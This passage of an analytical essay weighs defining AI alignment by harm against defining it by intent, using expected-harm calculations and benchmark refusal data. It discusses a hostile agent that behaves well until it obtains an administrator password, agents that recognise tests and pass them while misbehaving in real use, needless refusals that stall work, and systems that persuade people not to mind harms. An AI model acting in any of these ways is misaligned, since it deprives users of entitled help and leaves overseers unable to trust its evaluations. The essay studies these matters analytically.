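The study was small, the students decided alone instead of as a jury, and a trial may encourage people to look for someone to blame. But the students at the trials also gave higher estimates of the chance of a flood, which suggests that hindsight affected more than their willingness to blame. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes hindsight bias, which makes a bad outcome seem more predictable than it was, from outcome bias, which leads people to assume that whoever caused an accident was careless.

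Anyone who estimates an agent's expected harm after an incident could make both errors. Investigators of AI incidents can guard against them by cutting the agent's log just before the deletion, mixing it with logs of jobs that ended well, and asking engineers who don't know the outcomes to estimate the risk. Courts mostly lack this remedy, because a jury can hardly avoid knowing that there was an accident.

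Großmann is right that an outcome alone can't establish misalignment, but it can still be strong evidence of it. Suppose 90% of agents are careful and delete live data once in 10,000 jobs, while the other 10% are careless and do it once in 100. If an agent chosen at random deletes live data on its first job, the chance that it is careless rises from 10% to about 92%. *Hindsight Evidence*, a law review article, similarly treats the outcome of a decision as possible evidence of how risky or sensible the decision was.

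Judging by expected harm therefore answers his objection, but it takes away one of the definition's main attractions, because expected harm is much harder to observe than a missing database.

### Motive and competence

Christiano preferred a narrow definition partly because a broad one combines problems that need different techniques. Better information would help an agent that can't tell a live database from an old one, but it would make a hostile agent more dangerous. Calling both agents misaligned hides the difference that matters most for deciding what to do about them.

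A defender of the definition by intent can add that competence may improve without help from safety researchers. Customers pay for agents that make fewer mistakes, so developers will work on mistakes anyway, but customers can't demand the removal of a hostile aim that nobody has noticed. On this view, a definition that includes incompetence draws effort away from the problem that most needs it.

The reply is to keep a single goal and divide the work under it. A hospital's goal is for all its patients to recover, but it has separate departments for infections and broken bones, which need different treatments. Hubinger's decomposition already divides alignment this way, by separating good aims from capability robustness.

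This answers the worry about remedies, as long as people who call a system misaligned also state the cause. Anthropic did so in September 2026, when it named recklessness and biased reasoning as the faults in its models. An engineer who read only a headline calling a system misaligned would learn less under the definition by harm than under the definition by intent.

The claim that competence will improve by itself is only partly true. Developers do make models more capable, but people then give the models more work and broader permissions. Suppose an agent does 10,000 jobs a year and makes a serious mistake in one job in 1,000. If each mistake costs $1,000, the expected loss is $10,000 a year. Its successor makes a serious mistake in only one job in 10,000, so people give it 200,000 jobs a year and access to live systems, where each mistake costs $50,000. The successor is ten times as reliable,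 but the expected loss is now $1 million a year. The extra work may well be worth more than that, but not to an outsider who bears the loss and gets none of the benefit.

Improvement can also be uneven, as the mixed results for larger models in *The Hot Mess of AI* suggest. Anthropic reports that on cybersecurity tests in Claude Code, its programming tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more harmless ones.

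Defenders of the definition by intent are still right that greater competence usually makes a well-meaning system less harmful in any given job but makes a hostile one more harmful. Two systems with the same record of harm could therefore need very different precautions as they become more competent.

### Hostile systems that have not yet done harm

The hostile agent that behaves well while it waits is a problem for the definition by harm too. Suppose it looks after a company's server and is waiting for someone to give it the administrator's password. If alignment only requires that a system has caused no harm so far, this agent is aligned until it uses the password to do harm, which is too late to protect the company.

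This is probably the most damaging objection to the simple form of the definition. The reply is that harm should include what a system is disposed to do. A glass is fragile before anybody drops it, and an agent can likewise be dangerous before it has an opportunity. The expected harm from one kind of opportunity is:

expected harm = P(opportunity) × P(harmful act, if the opportunity arises) × severity

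If the hostile agent has a 2% chance of getting the password this year, and would certainly use it to destroy the company's systems at a cost of $5 million, its expected harm for the year is $100,000. A careless agent deletes 1,000 files or databases a year and gets one deletion in 10,000 wrong. Each mistake costs $500,000, so its expected harm is $50,000. The hostile agent is therefore worse, even though it hasn't harmed anyone yet.

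But nobody knows the middle term of the formula. Testers could estimate it by putting the agent in simulated situations where it receives the password. If it behaves well in n independent tests, they can be 95% confident that its rate of bad behaviour in such situations is below about 3/n, which is 1% after 300 tests. But this assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real use, and an agent that recognises tests could pass all 300 and still misuse a real password.

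Großmann cites evidence that this is a practical problem. In a 2026 study by Deckenbach and colleagues, models trained on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused more harmful requests on safety benchmarks, which suggests that recognising a test can inflate a model's score. He also cites a proof by Agarwal (2026) that, in general, no finite set of observations can certify that a system will be aligned for an unlimited range of inputs. This proof doesn't favour the definition by intent, because good aims are just as hard to certify from behaviour.

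Testers therefore have to work out what the agent would do if it believed nobody was checking. The natural way to predict this is to ask what the agent is trying to do, which is close to the question people must answer if they define alignment by intent. Someone who defines alignment by harm also needs an answer to it for the systems that could do the most damage.

The two definitions still differ. Under the definition by intent, a bad aim is itself the fault, while under the definition by harm it is evidence about future damage, and its importance depends on what the agent can do. The weak robot that wants only to beat its owner at chess has a poor aim but almost no expected harm. The expected harm is much greater for a well-meaning agent with bad judgement and full access to a hospital's records. So the reply succeeds, but supporters of the definition by harm can no longer say that their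 definition avoids theories of machine minds.

### Doing nothing

If alignment only requires avoiding harm, an agent's safest policy is to refuse every request, because it will then never do something like delete the wrong database. Many penalties for side effects similarly don't penalize inaction. Developers who took the definition literally would have a reason to build useless systems that avoid harm by refusing requests.

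Needless refusal is already a problem. XSTest, the first benchmark devoted to it, used 250 safe prompts to show that models refuse harmless requests that look like harmful ones. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. A later benchmark, OR-Bench, tested 32 models on 80,000 prompts and found that safer models also tended to refuse harmless requests more often.

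Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, tested newer models on biology. They wrote 47 tasks in protein design, such as planning a protein that binds to a given target, and made three versions of each. In one version the target is an ordinary human protein. In another it comes from a dangerous organism or is a toxin, and the remaining version falls in between. They also wrote 15 requests that are clearly harmful and have no defensive or medical purpose. These are the shares of requests that some of the 19 models refused:

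| Model | Ordinary human protein | Dangerous organism or toxin | Clearly harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Kimi K2.6 is close to the useless system the objection describes, at least for protein design. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of harmless requests, and Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many. Opus 4.6 had already refused every request in the most dangerous of the three versions, so the extra refusals barely improved safety on this test.

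But Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 refused very few harmless requests and nearly all of the clearly harmful ones. Developers therefore don't have to accept many needless refusals to stop the worst requests. The test included only 15 clearly harmful requests, though, so it can't show how these models would handle cleverer ones.

Weidener and colleagues rate models by how much more often the models refuse requests about dangerous targets than about harmless ones. This measure treats refusing the dangerous version as correct, which is debatable because those requests still describe legitimate research. For example, a scientist developing an antidote to a toxin needs to work on the toxin.

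Developers report far lower refusal rates for their own models. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, refused 0.09% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects when testers used it without extra instructions, and 0.47% in the claude.ai app. For Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* gives Anthropic's figure as 0.23%. In *RefusalBench*, the same model refused 32.9% of harmless requests, more than a hundred times Anthropic's figure.

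Both figures for Opus 4.5 can be right. Anthropic's tests cover many subjects, while *RefusalBench* covers one where companies have reason to be especially careful. Anthropic's figures for Opus 5 also exclude the extra safeguards it adds to released products, whereas Weidener and colleagues tested Claude models through Anthropic's public service. They think many of the refusals came from a general filter rather than the model's own judgement of the request. A rate of needless refusal therefore means little unless the tester reports what people asked for and which safeguards were on.

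Refusals can be more disruptive when the system is an agent. A person who gets a refusal from a chatbot can rephrase the question, but if an agent refuses one step in an automated research process, the whole process stops. Refusals may also make later refusals more likely. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers showed models examples of refusals and then gave them ordinary tasks. Llama 3.1 8B refused none of the tasks at first, but refused 14.8% after 20 examples. The effect varied a lot between models, and one of the Qwen3 models never refused more than 0.9%.

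The obvious reply is to count the harm of not helping. Suppose a refusal costs an honest user C, helping a malicious user causes harm H, and q is the probability that the user is malicious. If the refusal would actually prevent the harm, the system should refuse when q × H is greater than (1 − q) × C, which means when:

q > C / (C + H)

If a refusal costs $200 in work and the possible harm is $2,000, the system should refuse only if the chance of malice is above about 9%. If the possible harm is $1 million, that threshold falls to about 0.02%. A system that follows this rule will sometimes refuse honest people, but it won't refuse everybody.

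Researchers have begun to assess refusals in this way. The agent benchmark *BLINDSPOT* (2026) labels needless and justified refusals separately. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) covers requests for research that might harm other AI models, and grades them by how much a refusal would hinder safety research. In one setting where a refusal would hinder it little, Claude Opus refused 51% of the time and Kimi 55%. In the two settings where a refusal would hinder it a lot, Kimi refused less than 1% of the time and no other model refused at all. The grades are the researchers' own judgement, but they show that an assessment can take into account what is lost by refusing.

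An agent can also stop and ask instead of refusing or going ahead. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) recommends that agents hold back only when continuing without good grounds would be dangerous.

If every failure to help were a harm, an agent that did a family's shopping would be harming all the people it could have helped instead, like the people without wells in Baum's example. Counting failures to help as harms therefore requires a default for whom the system owes help, and how much. The most sensible default is that it owes its users the help it exists to provide, as far as that is safe for others. This works, but someone who defines alignment by harm must then also consider what the operator wants.

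### Differences between deployments

The same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. An agent that can only read files can't delete a database, however careless it is. If alignment depends on harm, it seems to depend on permissions, backups and the people nearby, so a developer can't say whether a model is aligned without knowing where people will use it.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make this argument about safety in *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main example is phishing, where a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may mention only an urgent project deadline. The malicious content is in the linked webpage or the attachment, which the model writing the email has no access to. The model could therefore refuse to write phishing emails only by also refusing to write harmless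 ones, such as marketing. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences elsewhere, for instance in software that scans incoming mail.

Großmann cites a mathematical result with a similar conclusion. Mattsson and colleagues (2026) show in a game-theoretic model that if an AI system can't tell honest users from malicious ones, any advice that fully helps the honest ones also helps the malicious ones.

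Narayanan and Kapoor are writing mainly about misuse, and think their argument applies less strongly to accidents. They make exceptions for material that is harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children, and accept that it makes sense to study models alone when people rely on them for legal or medical advice. Agents also weaken the argument a little. An agent that runs a whole phishing campaign can see the malicious webpage as well as the email, and an agent that reads a warning about a database has the context it needs. But a criminal can still divide the work between several agents so that none of them sees enough to recognize the harm.

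There is good evidence that context matters for reasons besides misuse. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. The model responded appropriately throughout 69% of the conversations without extra instructions, and 90% with the instructions it has in the claude.ai app. Weidener and colleagues gave five models several sets of general instructions. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Claude models, but by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three.

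A supporter of the definition by harm can reply that alignment should describe the deployed system, which includes the model, its instructions, its tools and permissions, and any monitoring. Customers want to know about that whole system. PocketOS, for example, would have gained little from learning that the model behind its agent behaved well in another company's product.

The reply gives a clear answer for a particular deployment, but developers also have to decide whether to release a model before most deployments exist. If they let anyone download the model, they may never learn what people connect it to. They could instead give a conditional verdict, for example that the model is aligned when used as a coding assistant that lacks permission to delete live data. Cullen (2024) similarly argues in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and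 others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket rules against either are unhelpful.

A hostile model in a secure enough environment would be expected to cause almost no harm, so the deployed system would count as aligned. That seems wrong, and it would be dangerous if someone relaxed the security because of it. Developers would still need a separate description of the model and its aims. They would also have to decide what counts as part of the deployed system, which was already difficult for the predictive-policing software and its patrols.

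The definition by intent has this problem too. A model can have a different operator in every deployment, and a prompt that gives it a new role may change what it seems to be trying to do. Supporters of the definition by intent can reply that a model keeps some tendencies wherever people use it, such as a habit of checking what its operator wants, but supporters of the definition by harm can say the same of a habit of checking for danger.

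### Disagreement about harm

People disagree about which outcomes are harmful and how bad they are. Some would call a joke about religion harmful, and others would call it harmful to refuse to tell the joke. Großmann argues that human values vary between people, conflict with each other and change over time. He cites research on removing bias from language software, in which the researchers wanted the software to stop associating "receptionist" with women but keep associating "queen" with women. They had to judge which association was a harmful stereotype and which was part of a word's meaning, and they could not settle that by measurement.

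Companies seem to disagree as well. The models in *RefusalBench* refused between 0% and 91.5% of the same requests about ordinary human proteins. Weidener and colleagues found no clear difference between American and Asian models, though they tested too few models to rule one out. Much of the variation was between companies, since all four Claude models refused about a third or more of these requests. Some of the disagreement may be about how likely misuse is rather than what counts as harm.

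If "harm" means whatever a company wants to avoid, the definition gives outsiders little protection. The company could write its own list of harms and call its system aligned for avoiding them all.

The usual reply is that "what the operator wants" is just as contested. Christiano himself found it hard to define, and when the operator is an organisation, its sales department may want an agent to email every customer while its lawyers want it to email none.

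This shows that the definition by intent has a similar problem, but it doesn't solve the problem for the definition by harm. The problem is also harder there in one respect, because an agent that doesn't know what its operator wants can often ask, whereas one that may affect thousands of strangers can't ask them all, and they wouldn't agree if it did. But the operator's answer shows only what the operator wants, not whether the action is acceptable to anyone else.

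A better reply is that people agree about many of the harms that matter most. Hardly anyone disputes that a plane crash or the loss of a hospital's records is harmful. A definition can start with such cases and use explicit rules for the rest, as the OECD and the European Union do when they list the harms that make an event an incident. The lists are debatable, but they are public, and people other than the developer can help write them.

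Gabriel and Keeling would rely on principles that come from a fair process for the disputed cases. Großmann finds this more plausible than a single correct set of values, but replies that people then have to agree on what makes a process fair. That is true, but people who disagree about values do sometimes accept a common procedure, as when someone thinks a court decided a case wrongly and still accepts its right to decide.

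AI systems may also change the values by which people judge them. Großmann calls this "performative target shift", and suggests that widespread use of AI could gradually make people more willing to let AI systems act for themselves. A system could then lower its measured harm by persuading people not to mind what it does to them. People who are happy using a flattering chatbot may already be an example. An operator's wishes can shift in the same way, so defining alignment by intent has the same problem. Recording in advance what counts as harm would stop a system from lowering its measured harm this way, but people would still need to revise the record when they change their minds for good reasons.
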